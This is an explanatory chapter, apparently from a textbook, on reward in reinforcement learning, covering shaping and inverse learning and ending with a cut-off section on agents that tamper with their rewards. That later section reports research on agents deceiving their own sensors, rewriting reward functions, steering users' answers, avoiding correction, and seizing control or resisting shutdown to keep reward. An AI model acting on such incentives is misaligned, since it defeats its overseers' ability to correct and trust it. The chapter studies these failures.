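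Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For example, dynamic programming can calculate the variance of a policy's return exactly, but it cannot find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance in the same way. For measures it cannot calculate exactly, Marthe and colleagues approximate each distribution by N points and prove that the error grows at most with the square of the number of steps. They tested this on a chain of 70 steps with 1,000 points, and the errors grew in that pattern. The guarantee is loose, since it allows an error of 24.5 in the average of the worst tenth of returns, when returns can only lie between 0 and 70.

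Marthe and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't contradict the use of running totals, which change the MDP. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine the two ideas. Their agent stores a distribution of future returns for every pair of process state and *stock*, a running total that it updates by

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ.

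Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the same units as the rewards still to come, so the agent needs no separate record of the date. In finite runs without discounting, this method can optimise any expected utility, including the courier's square-root utility. It can also optimise some measures that are not expected utilities, which classical dynamic programming with the same stock cannot do.

With discounting, the measure must also give the same ranking when we multiply every return by γ. The square root meets this condition, since √(γx) = √γ · √x, but the exponential does not. So although the exponential needs no memory without discounting, stock alone is not enough to handle it with discounting. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the method fails in some MDP if the measure violates either this condition or their version of independence.

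Infinite runs create another problem. Suppose the owner only wants the robot to deliver its one parcel eventually, so her utility is 1 if the return is above zero and 0 otherwise. Every morning the robot can deliver the parcel or wait. Discounting makes a late delivery worth less, but its return is still above zero, so waiting one more day does not lower the utility she can get. A robot that always breaks this tie by waiting never delivers the parcel. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method works for infinite discounted runs if small changes in the distribution of returns can produce only proportionately small changes in the measure. This condition rules out the jump at zero. It also rules out the square root, whose slope grows without bound near zero. They leave open whether the condition needs to be this strong.

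They also built a learning agent on these principles and tested it on small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. The designer can ask for a return of 15 by setting the starting stock to −15 and rewarding the agent for bringing the sum of stock and return as close to zero as possible. After a single training run, the agent could reach different specific scores in Pong, depending on its starting stock.

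## The reward signal in reinforcement learning, 1988–2004

### Learning from a received signal

Bellman's methods need a complete model that gives the probability of every next state and the reward for every action. The courier's owner rarely has one, because nobody has counted how often the bridge is open. Poole and Mackworth's *Reinforcement Learning* defines reinforcement learning as the same kind of planning without a specified model of the transitions or rewards. The agent acts, observes the resulting state, receives a numerical reward, and estimates returns from that experience.

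In 1988 Sutton described a way to do this called *temporal-difference learning*. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate of a state's value with the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It then closes part of the gap:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ],

where the step size α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot sets out for the bridge every morning and gets no reward on the way. It values the depot at 5, the far side of the bridge at 8 and the closed barrier at 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. On Monday it reaches the far side, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from the depot. That is 2.2 more than the current estimate, so the robot raises the depot's value by a tenth of the difference, to 5.22. On Tuesday it meets the barrier, which is worth 0.9 from the depot, and lowers the depot's value to about 4.79. If the bridge is open half the time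 and the other two estimates stay the same, the depot's value eventually fluctuates around 4.05, the average of 7.2 and 0.9. The robot doesn't need to estimate how often the bridge is open, because it meets the two results equally often.

To choose a route using V, the robot must also predict where each route leads. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, avoids this by storing a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. This is the expected return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. The robot usually picks the action with the highest Q, but sometimes tries another in case its estimates are wrong. These methods can work on problems as large as backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network to produce a program that played the game far better than any earlier program.

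Savage's decision maker decides how much she values a consequence, whereas a reinforcement learner receives a number from its environment. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, describe this reward as a "special scalar observation" that arrives at every step. By convention, the reward calculation counts as part of the environment even if it runs on a chip inside the robot, because the agent must not be able to change it at will. A designer can therefore train a robot to deliver parcels even if it has no concept of a parcel, provided something else can recognise a delivery and send the reward.

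### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed as maximizing a reward signal. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) credit it to Sutton in 2004 and to a 2017 lecture by the computer scientist Michael Littman. It also appears in Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto. Bowling and colleagues give each phrase of the hypothesis a precise meaning.

The reward hypothesis covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. The goal doesn't depend on the environment, although the environment limits which histories the agent can bring about. Because the hypothesis refers to an "expected value", these preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it doesn't cover a person with Allais's preferences unless we redescribe the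 outcomes. The "cumulative sum" requires that rewards from separate steps be added together. Bowling and colleagues interpret this broadly, using one formula that covers plain totals, long-run averages and discounts that vary from step to step.

"Scalar" means that the reward is a single number, so the designer has to weigh different goals against each other. In one example, the designer of an autonomous taxi wants it to be safe, punctual and economical with energy, and would have to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. "Received" is ambiguous. The agent may be able to calculate the reward from its own observations, or someone who observes more may have to send it. The owner of a robot courier, for instance, hears customers' complaints that never reach the robot.

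The remaining phrase, "can be well thought of as", makes the hypothesis weaker than it might seem. For Bowling and colleagues, the hypothesis requires only that some reward and discount rank policies in the same order as the goal does. It can hold even if people and animals have no reward signal inside them and a designer can't find the right one.

If the reward can depend on the whole history, the change in utility at each step always works as the reward, although an agent might need a complete memory of its past to calculate it. The reward hypothesis becomes a substantial claim when the reward has to be Markov, and Bowling and colleagues prove that it then needs one further axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) and *The Reward Hypothesis is False* both give goals that no Markov reward can express. Even so, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*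 (2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions.

Even when a suitable reward exists, a designer can easily write an unsuitable one. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for taking pieces, it may take pieces and lose the game. In a maze, a reward of 1 for getting out, without discounting, makes an escape after a thousand steps as good as one after ten. Designers often give −1 for every step instead, so that a quicker escape earns a higher total reward.

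### "Reward is enough"

"Reward is enough", by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. This is a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis, which is about goals rather than intelligence. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recall where it buried them and some social skill to mislead thieves. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs to understand utensils, and perhaps to persuade children to make less mess. The paper's main artificial example is AlphaZero, a program that discovered new opening sequences in Go when its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game.

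A footnote in the paper warns readers not to confuse the two hypotheses, and neither implies the other. Maximising a simple reward in a rich enough world might produce every ability we call intelligence even if some goals are impossible to write as a reward. Or rewards might be able to express every goal, but trial and error might be a hopeless way to pursue most of them.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that the path to general intelligence may not depend much on the choice of reward, since many rewards demand the same abilities. The choice still matters to a designer who cares how the agent uses those abilities. A robot that maximises cleanliness and one that maximises the cook's approval may handle knives equally well, but only the first has a reason to discourage cooking, because cooking makes a mess.

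*Building artificial intelligence*, a reply published by TechTalks in July 2021, calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence. The second objection is too strong, because AlphaZero is evidence, though from a game with fixed rules and an undisputed winner. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that any behaviour maximises some reward, so the claim has content only if the reward is simple and was not chosen to produce the behaviour. They say they intend this, but the hypothesis doesn't limit how complicated the reward may be or specify how rich the environment must be, so it is hard to see what result would refute it.

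Another reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, argues for vector rewards, which keep a separate entry for each objective, instead of a single number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) presented the case to readers concerned with AI safety in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. Silver and colleagues had already argued in their paper that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. This works for the taxi if its designer knows the weights and they stay fixed. If she is unsure of them, separate entries at least let her see how much safety the taxi is giving up for punctuality.

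### Constants and the length of a run

Designers often adjust rewards to speed up learning, so they need to know which adjustments leave the goal unchanged. The courier robot's owner could add seven to the utility of every final consequence without changing any choice. Adding a constant to every step's reward could change which route the robot takes, because it prefers the higher total, and a five-step route receives the constant five times while a two-step route receives it only twice.

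| | Two-step route | Five-step route |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −2 | −5 |
| After adding 2 per step | 2 | 5 |

The robot now takes the longer route because the constant is added at every step, and the robot's choices determine how many steps there are. The constant would not affect the robot's choice if every run had the same length or if runs never ended. In a run that never ends, with γ = 0.9, adding 2 to every step adds 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, or 20, to the value of every policy.

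The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, but the zero of a reward scale matters when a run can end early, because ending the run is the same as receiving 0 from then on. A negative reward therefore makes a step worse than having no more steps. Suppose a robot earns 3 for a delivery that takes five steps at −1 each, for a total of −2. If driving into the river ends the run after one step, for a total of −1, the robot will drive into the river. A designer who chose −1 to make the robot hurry probably did not mean to compare a slow delivery with the loss of the robot.

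### Potential-based shaping

A robot that receives a reward of 1 for a delivery and nothing otherwise may wander for a long time before its first reward, with nothing to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as *shaping*. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how this went wrong in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. If each metre gained earns a reward of 1, a loop that goes ten metres closer and ten metres back earns 10 each time. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the effects of such early attempts on the best policy as unpredictable.

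The obvious repair is to take away as much for each metre lost as the agent earns for each metre gained, so that a loop earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this idea general. Give every process state s a *potential* Φ(s), which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Then add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions come to

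[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where it started, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

A two-step corridor is enough to check this. The start has potential 0.5, the middle 0.8 and the goal 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the only original reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

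| Step | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.20 |

The original return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the new one is 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.4, lower by the starting potential of 0.5. An agent that goes back to the start once before finishing takes four steps, and its return is 0.729 with the original rewards and 0.229 with the new ones, again a difference of 0.5. Going back therefore lowers the return by 0.171 in both cases.

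Without the condition on the end of the run, shaping can change which behavior is best. If the goal had a potential of −2, reaching it after T steps would give a return of 0.9^(T−1) − 2 × 0.9^T − 0.5, which equals −0.8 × 0.9^(T−1) − 0.5. The first term is a loss that shrinks as T grows, so the agent would do best by never reaching the goal. The same condition explains why adding a constant to every reward can cause trouble. Adding 2 at every step is equivalent to shaping with a potential of −20 in every state (since 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2), which is harmless if runs never end but violates the condition if they do.

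Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some MDP, so a designer who knows nothing about the transitions can safely make only these changes. In a single decision, we could add any function of the state to the rewards because the action did not affect the state. When actions affect the state, we can add only differences of this kind.

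The true value of each state makes a good potential. In the corridor, these values are 0.9 for the start and 1 for the middle. Both steps forward then have a new reward of 0, and a step back from the middle has 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, so the agent can find the best policy by looking one step ahead. If the true values were known, there would be no need to train an agent, but an approximation helps, and Ng and colleagues give ways to build potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals.

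Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that the potential acts like a set of initial Q-values. In the corridor, an agent that receives the shaped reward and starts with every Q at 0 has an error of 0.22 on its first step. An agent that receives only the original reward, but has initial Q-values of 0.5 at the start and 0.8 in the middle, has the same error, 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. Wiewiora shows that the two make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad class of action-selection rules, behave identically. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the agent the designer's guess about how to reach the goal, and experience can correct a bad guess. The bicycle agent's extra rewards changed the goal, so more experience made it better at riding in circles.

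### Inferring rewards from behaviour

If many reward functions produce the same behaviour, the behaviour alone can't show which one an agent is following. This is a problem for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that already acts well. The method appeals to designers because people can drive a car much more easily than they can write down what makes driving good. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and identifies this degeneracy as a key difficulty. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

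Behavior is also consistent with a wide range of less trivial reward functions. The battery-powered robot in the dynamic programming example made short rounds, worth 6 each, instead of long rounds, worth 10, because a long round required a day of charging. With γ = 0.9, it would have done the same for any long round worth less than 11.4. An observer who knows that a short round is worth 6 and charging 0 therefore learns only that a long round is worth at most 11.4, and it could even be worth −1,000. The observer can't tell how close the choice was, because the robot always takes the best action. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's questions determined much more because they varied the probability until the owner was indifferent.

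An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward function than one that always chooses the best action. A common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that worse mistakes are less likely. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's value minus the value of the best action, and β measures how reliable the agent is. One long round is worth 1.4 less to the robot than its best action, so with β = 1 it would make long rounds about 20% of the time. An observer who knows β can calculate the 1.4 from the 20%, and then the reward of 10 from the 1.4.

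*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what cannot be determined about the reward function from each kind of evidence, even with unlimited data from a known environment.

| Evidence | What it leaves open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
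| How often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action | Shaping, and how a step's reward is split among possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons between whole runs | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole runs | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole runs, and the scale |

The last row is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in terms of rewards. Potential-based shaping lowers the return of every run by k, the potential of the starting state, and scaling the rewards by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant. Together they give the positive affine transformations, which don't change the choices a utility function implies.

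The comparisons have to be noisy to show how much better one run is than another. If people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, they prefer a run with a return 1 higher about 73% of the time, and one with a return 2 higher about 88% of the time, so the percentages measure the gaps. A person who never erred would reveal only the order of the runs, which is not enough information when outcomes are uncertain. But measuring the gaps this way depends on the formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

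Most of this ambiguity is harmless to a designer who wants a good policy in the same environment, because the candidate rewards lead to the same policy. It causes problems when the environment changes. On the dry road, with a 10% chance of breakage, the fast route had an average reward of 7 for both the courier's owner and the owner with insured parcels. Someone who knew the robot's exact Q-values on dry roads therefore could not distinguish the two owners, although they wanted different routes on ice. Nor could they rule out an owner who values a delivery at 2.5 and a breakage at 47.5, for whom the average is also 7 on the dry road but rises to 16 on ice, where 30% of parcels break.

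Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities change. For any choice of numbers, some reward function fits the old evidence perfectly and has those numbers as its average rewards for the affected actions. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. A designer could formally remove the ambiguity by giving the fast route a reward of 7 regardless of the next state, but that value would be wrong as soon as the road froze.

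More data from the same road does not help, but Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could. If we also learned that the first owner's average reward on ice is 1, we would have two equations for the value x of a prompt delivery and the value y of a breakage,

0.9x + 0.1y = 7 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 1,

and only x = 10 and y = −20 satisfy both.

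## Agents that seek reward and agents that seek states of the world, 2000–2025

Suppose the courier's owner values a prompt, intact delivery at 10 and a breakage at −20. We can build these values into a robot in two ways. A reward-seeking robot has sensors that register deliveries and breakages and send it 10 or −20 along with its other observations, and it maximises the expected sum of the numbers it receives. A utility-based robot stores the two values in its own program and never receives a utility as input. It uses a model of the world to estimate how likely each plan is to get a parcel to the customer intact, and picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

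On most days the two robots take the same route. They behave differently if they can register a delivery by scanning the parcel's barcode in the depot. The reward-seeking robot does this because it gets a reward of 10 with no risk of a breakage. The utility-based robot predicts that the parcel will still be in the depot, so it sees no value in the false scan. Both descriptions are idealized, since they assume that the agent has adopted the designer's goal as its own, and trained systems may not behave like either robot.

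### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealised reward-seeking agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. At each step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. If the last step is m, AIXI takes the action aₜ that achieves the maximum in

max over aₜ Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ over q of 2^(−|q|).

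In the last sum, q runs over all the computer programs that would output the percepts e₁ to eₘ if given the actions a₁ to aₘ. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. Its length in bits is |q|, so one extra bit halves its weight. Suppose only two programs fit everything the courier robot has seen, a 20-bit one that predicts an open bridge tomorrow and a 22-bit one that predicts a closed bridge. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI would give the open bridge a probability of 0.8. (The formula omits the division that turns weights into probabilities, because it would be the same for every action.)

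The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last step. Each Σ over percepts averages over what might happen next, and each max picks the best action given what has happened so far. This is dynamic programming with the whole history in place of the process state.

No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program. AIXI is still useful for working out what reward maximisation would lead to if the agent's intelligence were not a limitation. Only the term in square brackets refers to reward, so we can replace it with a utility u(h) of the whole history h of actions and percepts. AIXI is then the special case in which u(h) is the sum of the rewards in h.

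### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave agents like AIXI a *delusion box*, which rewrites observations before they reach the agent. Part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other part is a program for the box to run. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

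For the reward-seeking agent, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 gives an expected average of at least P. Leaving it alone gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which allows for a perfect reward in worlds with no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

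P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 by honest work will cheat by the time it is 67% sure that the box works, and one that averages 0.9 will cheat by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this sure.

Their goal-seeking agent receives no reward, but has a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, halved for each step of delay. Suppose a courier's goal is to see a signed receipt, which takes five steps to obtain honestly and two steps to display with the box. The courier will use the box once P exceeds 1/8. Replacing rewards with a utility function therefore doesn't prevent self-delusion if the utility depends only on observations. The prediction-seeking agent, whose utility comes from predicting its next observation, programs the box to show something predictable.

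Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. Its utility is higher when its history was less probable in advance, because surprising observations rule out more hypotheses. It can't learn anything about the outside world from the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may be the best suited to general artificial intelligence, but it would be unreliable at delivering parcels, since it would do so only when it could learn something.

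They then let the environment change the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if something changes its code. They argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its original code. The reward-seeking agent can still see threats coming, because it has to falsify only the reward, not its other observations. Most of these results are informal arguments, which they call "statements" rather than theorems.

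The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) gives an agent the same option in a small grid world. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward is about 10¹⁶, far more than it could get otherwise.

### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, took his solution from human motives. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about the dogs and not about what he could see. His agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h. It then calculates

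u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where z runs over the possible sequences of hidden events behind the observations, and u_q(h, z) is the utility of the history if those events occurred.

Suppose a parcel is worth 10 if the customer gets it and 0 if she doesn't. A robot that leaves it at her door might estimate a 95% chance that she gets it, which gives a utility of 9.5. A robot that scans the barcode in the depot has the same scan in its records, but its history also includes its own actions, so it estimates a 0% chance that she gets the parcel. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the utility has to be a function of the whole history, because the agent's model depends on everything the agent has seen and done.

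Hibbard worked through an example with three switches that change in a nearly regular pattern. The agent sees two of them on displays, which it can overwrite, and its utility is 1 whenever its action matches the third. The third switch copies the position that one of the visible switches had a step earlier, so an agent that has just looked can match it every time. After one overwritten step, the agent would be right only 99% of the time, because the pattern breaks once in a hundred steps on average. If it kept overwriting, its accuracy would fall towards 50%. The agent therefore does not overwrite the displays.

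Hibbard acknowledged that this is an example and not a general proof. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would not need observations, so it would lose nothing by falsifying them. A larger difficulty is that the designer has to specify the utility before the agent has learned its model. For a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy", the agent must find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and his health. If it finds the wrong thing, it will pursue the wrong thing even without deceiving itself. In a separate note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that his agents need an accurate model but answers that a bad model causes much simpler failures, such as trying to dry one's hair with a pistol.

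### Agents that learn their utility function

If the designer can't specify the utility function, the agent could try to learn it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that are uncertain among several utility functions. *Value learners &amp; wireheading* summarises his rule. For each action, the agent considers every history that might follow and evaluates it with the utility functions that would be probable given that history:

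Σ over h of P(h | a) × Σ over U of P(U | h) × U(h).

Because P(U | h) depends on the future history, an agent can have an incentive to manipulate the evidence about U. Suppose a customer is equally likely to want her parcel in a locker or at her door. The robot can always reach the locker, but it reaches the door only 60% of the time. A parcel is worth 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong place. If the robot asks a neutral question and follows her answer, its expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8. Now suppose everyone says yes when asked, "The locker is fine, isn't it?" A robot that believes every answer calculates an expected utility of 1 for asking this leading question, so it asks it instead of the neutral one.

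*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this failure, in which the robot steers the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy, from self-delusion, in which it would fake a delivery. The robot would stop if it understood that everybody gives the same answer to the leading question. The answer would then leave both preferences at probability ½, and the robot's best option would be the locker, with an expected utility of only 0.5.

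In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) looked for conditions under which an agent has no reason to manipulate its own learning in this way. He found that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warned that this may be too restrictive and that nobody yet knew of general agents with the required features.

### Tampering with the reward function or its input

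A reward-seeking agent could change the program that calculates its reward, or it could leave the program alone and feed it false information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate these with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the courier, three paths lead from an action to a later reward:

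- action → parcels → sensor reading → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → sensors → sensor reading → reward

The owner wants the robot to earn its reward by moving parcels. The robot could instead edit the reward program to give 100 per scan, which uses the path through the reward function, or show the scanner a barcode in the depot, which uses the path through the sensors. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. Removing every such path guarantees that the incentive is absent. But a path shows only that an incentive is possible, since the effect might be too small to matter or might go the wrong way.

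In their main example, an agent pushes objects around a grid and is meant to bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, which the agent can correct by visiting the user. Stepping on one special tile flips the sign of the reward for rocks, and stepping on another does the same for diamonds. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by making both rewards positive and bringing both kinds of object to the goal area.

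One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to evaluate future states with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by planning to rewrite the function, because it judges that plan with the current one. But an agent that also foresees how a new function would change its later behaviour has a reason to protect the old one. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current function would always guide it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

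Another remedy is to treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's instructions as evidence about it. An agent designed this way goes to the user as soon as it can. It has no reason to corrupt the evidence if it understands how the evidence arises. But the designer has to specify how the user's instructions relate to what the user wants, and a mistake in that specification could make the agent ignore a valid correction.

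Everitt and colleagues consider Hibbard's idea of addressing input tampering by basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. In principle, a reward function that takes the full history as input could also work. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a designer could reward only that policy, but programming the policy directly would be easier.

| Design | Incentive that may remain |
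|---|---|
| Maximise whatever reward arrives | Change the reward function or deceive the sensors |
| Use the current reward function and plan for later changes to it | Protect the current function, even from correction |
| Use the current reward function and ignore later changes | None to change or protect the function |
| Learn the intended function from the user | Get more information from the user, perhaps by unwelcome means |
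| Base rewards on beliefs and ignore later changes to the agent's model | None to change the model, if the reward function is fixed |

A designer can combine these designs in an agent that bases rewards on its beliefs and ignores later changes to both its model and its reward function. Under the paper's assumptions, this agent has neither incentive to tamper. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people can read the reward function, because the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. The belief-based design also works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. None of these designs helps if the owner has specified the wrong goal.

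### How far the two functions are interchangeable

*What is ambitious value learning?* claims that the choice between a utility function and a reward function makes no material difference, as long as both can depend on history. This claim seems hard to reconcile with the delusion box. *Utility versus Reward function* works out when the claim holds.

Suppose the agent knows how many steps it will take. Turning rewards into a utility function is easy, because the utility of a complete world can be the sum of the rewards in it. In the other direction, we start with a utility U over worlds, which may depend on facts the agent never observes, such as whether the customer found her parcel. The agent can respond only to its history, so it can't behave differently in two worlds that have given it the same history. Only the average utility of the worlds w that fit a history therefore matters for its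 choices:

Ū(h) = Σ over w of P(w | h) × U(w).

To spread Ū over the steps, we fix any reference policy and let V(h) be the expected utility of following it from history h onwards. If the reward for each step is the change in V, where Bowling and colleagues used the change in utility, the rewards add up to Ū for the final history minus a constant.

Suppose the utility is 1 if the customer gets her parcel, and in the morning she has a 0.8 chance of getting it under the reference policy. Leaving the parcel at her door raises the chance to 0.95, so the reward is 0.15. Showing the barcode in the depot doesn't change the chance, so the reward is 0. If the day ends with the parcel still in the depot, the reward is −0.8. This reward ranks the robot's policies in the same order as the utility function.

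However, this reward differs from the number that a scanner sends, since it has to be calculated from the true history, using the same probabilities as the agent. If a separate computer calculates it and the robot can send that computer a false history, a robot that maximises the number it receives will have an incentive to lie. A utility-based robot would judge the same lie with its present model and see that it doesn't help the customer. Both kinds of function can express the same rankings of policies, but robots built around them may behave differently.

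The same distinction applies to memory. A robot that maximises its own future estimate of utility has a reason to erase its memory of failing to deliver, but one that maximises expected utility does not.

When runs never end, any discounted reward that stays within fixed limits still has an equivalent utility function, but a utility function may not have an equivalent reward. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B forever, and its utility is 1 if it always chooses A and 0 if it ever chooses B. If the reference policy always chooses B, the expected utility V is 0 after every history, so all the rewards are 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer A.

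Choosing "always A" as the reference policy fixes this case. V is then 1 until the first B, which brings a penalty. But the penalty has to grow without limit the later the first B comes. Otherwise, discounting would shrink the penalty for a late enough B to almost nothing, although the utility function makes a late B as bad as an early one.

The equivalence also requires exact probabilities, which no real agent has. For practical purposes, *Utility versus Reward function* recommends utility functions when the designer knows which final outcomes are best, and reward functions when she knows the best local moves but not necessarily the best outcomes.

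### Mistaking the message for its meaning

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent can't determine from its observations what its reward is for. If a large reward signals that something about the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that we were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

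An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), describes two hypotheses such an agent might consider. One is that its reward equals the number somebody types at a keyboard, and the other is that it equals how satisfied the operators are. Both predict the same reward as long as the operators honestly type in their satisfaction. To tell them apart, the agent can take over the keyboard and observe what reward it gets.

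Suppose ordinary work earns 0.8 per step under both hypotheses. Taking over the keyboard earns 1 if the reward is the typed number and 0 if it is the operators' satisfaction. With 100 steps left and each hypothesis at probability ½, ordinary work has an expected total of 80. If the agent spends one step on the test and then does whatever works best, it expects

0.5 + 99 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8) = 89.6.

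The test is worthwhile even if the agent assigns the keyboard hypothesis a probability of only 4%. When the agent types a 1, it receives a 1, as the keyboard hypothesis predicted.

Writing in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. The danger is what the agent would do to keep its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the best policy for a reward maximiser includes making sure nobody can switch it off or stop it from tampering with its reward. The prospect of tampering later would then give the agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people beforehand.

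This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent has to think of the keyboard hypothesis and give it a non-negligible probability. It has to be able to test the hypothesis without risking much, which it can't do if the operators are likely to notice the test and shut it down. It must also be able to control the reward and defeat the people who try to stop it. Each of these assumptions is easier to doubt for a robot that can only drive and scan parcels than for a system with internet access and much better planning than ours.

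Another objection is that training an agent with reward may not produce one that pursues reward. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists this among the questions put to Cohen. The objection is to applying the analysis to trained systems, not to the analysis of an agent that does plan to maximise its reward.

A designer could also change how the agent handles its uncertainty. The 2020 paper proposes an agent that values each plan by the most pessimistic of the hypotheses it takes seriously. Taking over the keyboard is worth 0 under the satisfaction hypothesis, while ordinary work is worth 0.8 under both hypotheses, so the agent keeps working as long as it takes the satisfaction hypothesis seriously. Cohen and colleagues discuss risk aversion, imitating people, and planning only for the short term as possible remedies, but have concerns about all three.

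Their argument covers any agent that learns its goal from observations, including observations other than rewards. If a value learner treats a customer's answer as evidence of what she wants, it has to decide whether the goal is her satisfaction or the answer itself. Hibbard's agent avoids this ambiguity because its designer specifies the utility in advance, but that specification has to match the right part of a model the agent hasn't learned yet.

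### When the predictions run out

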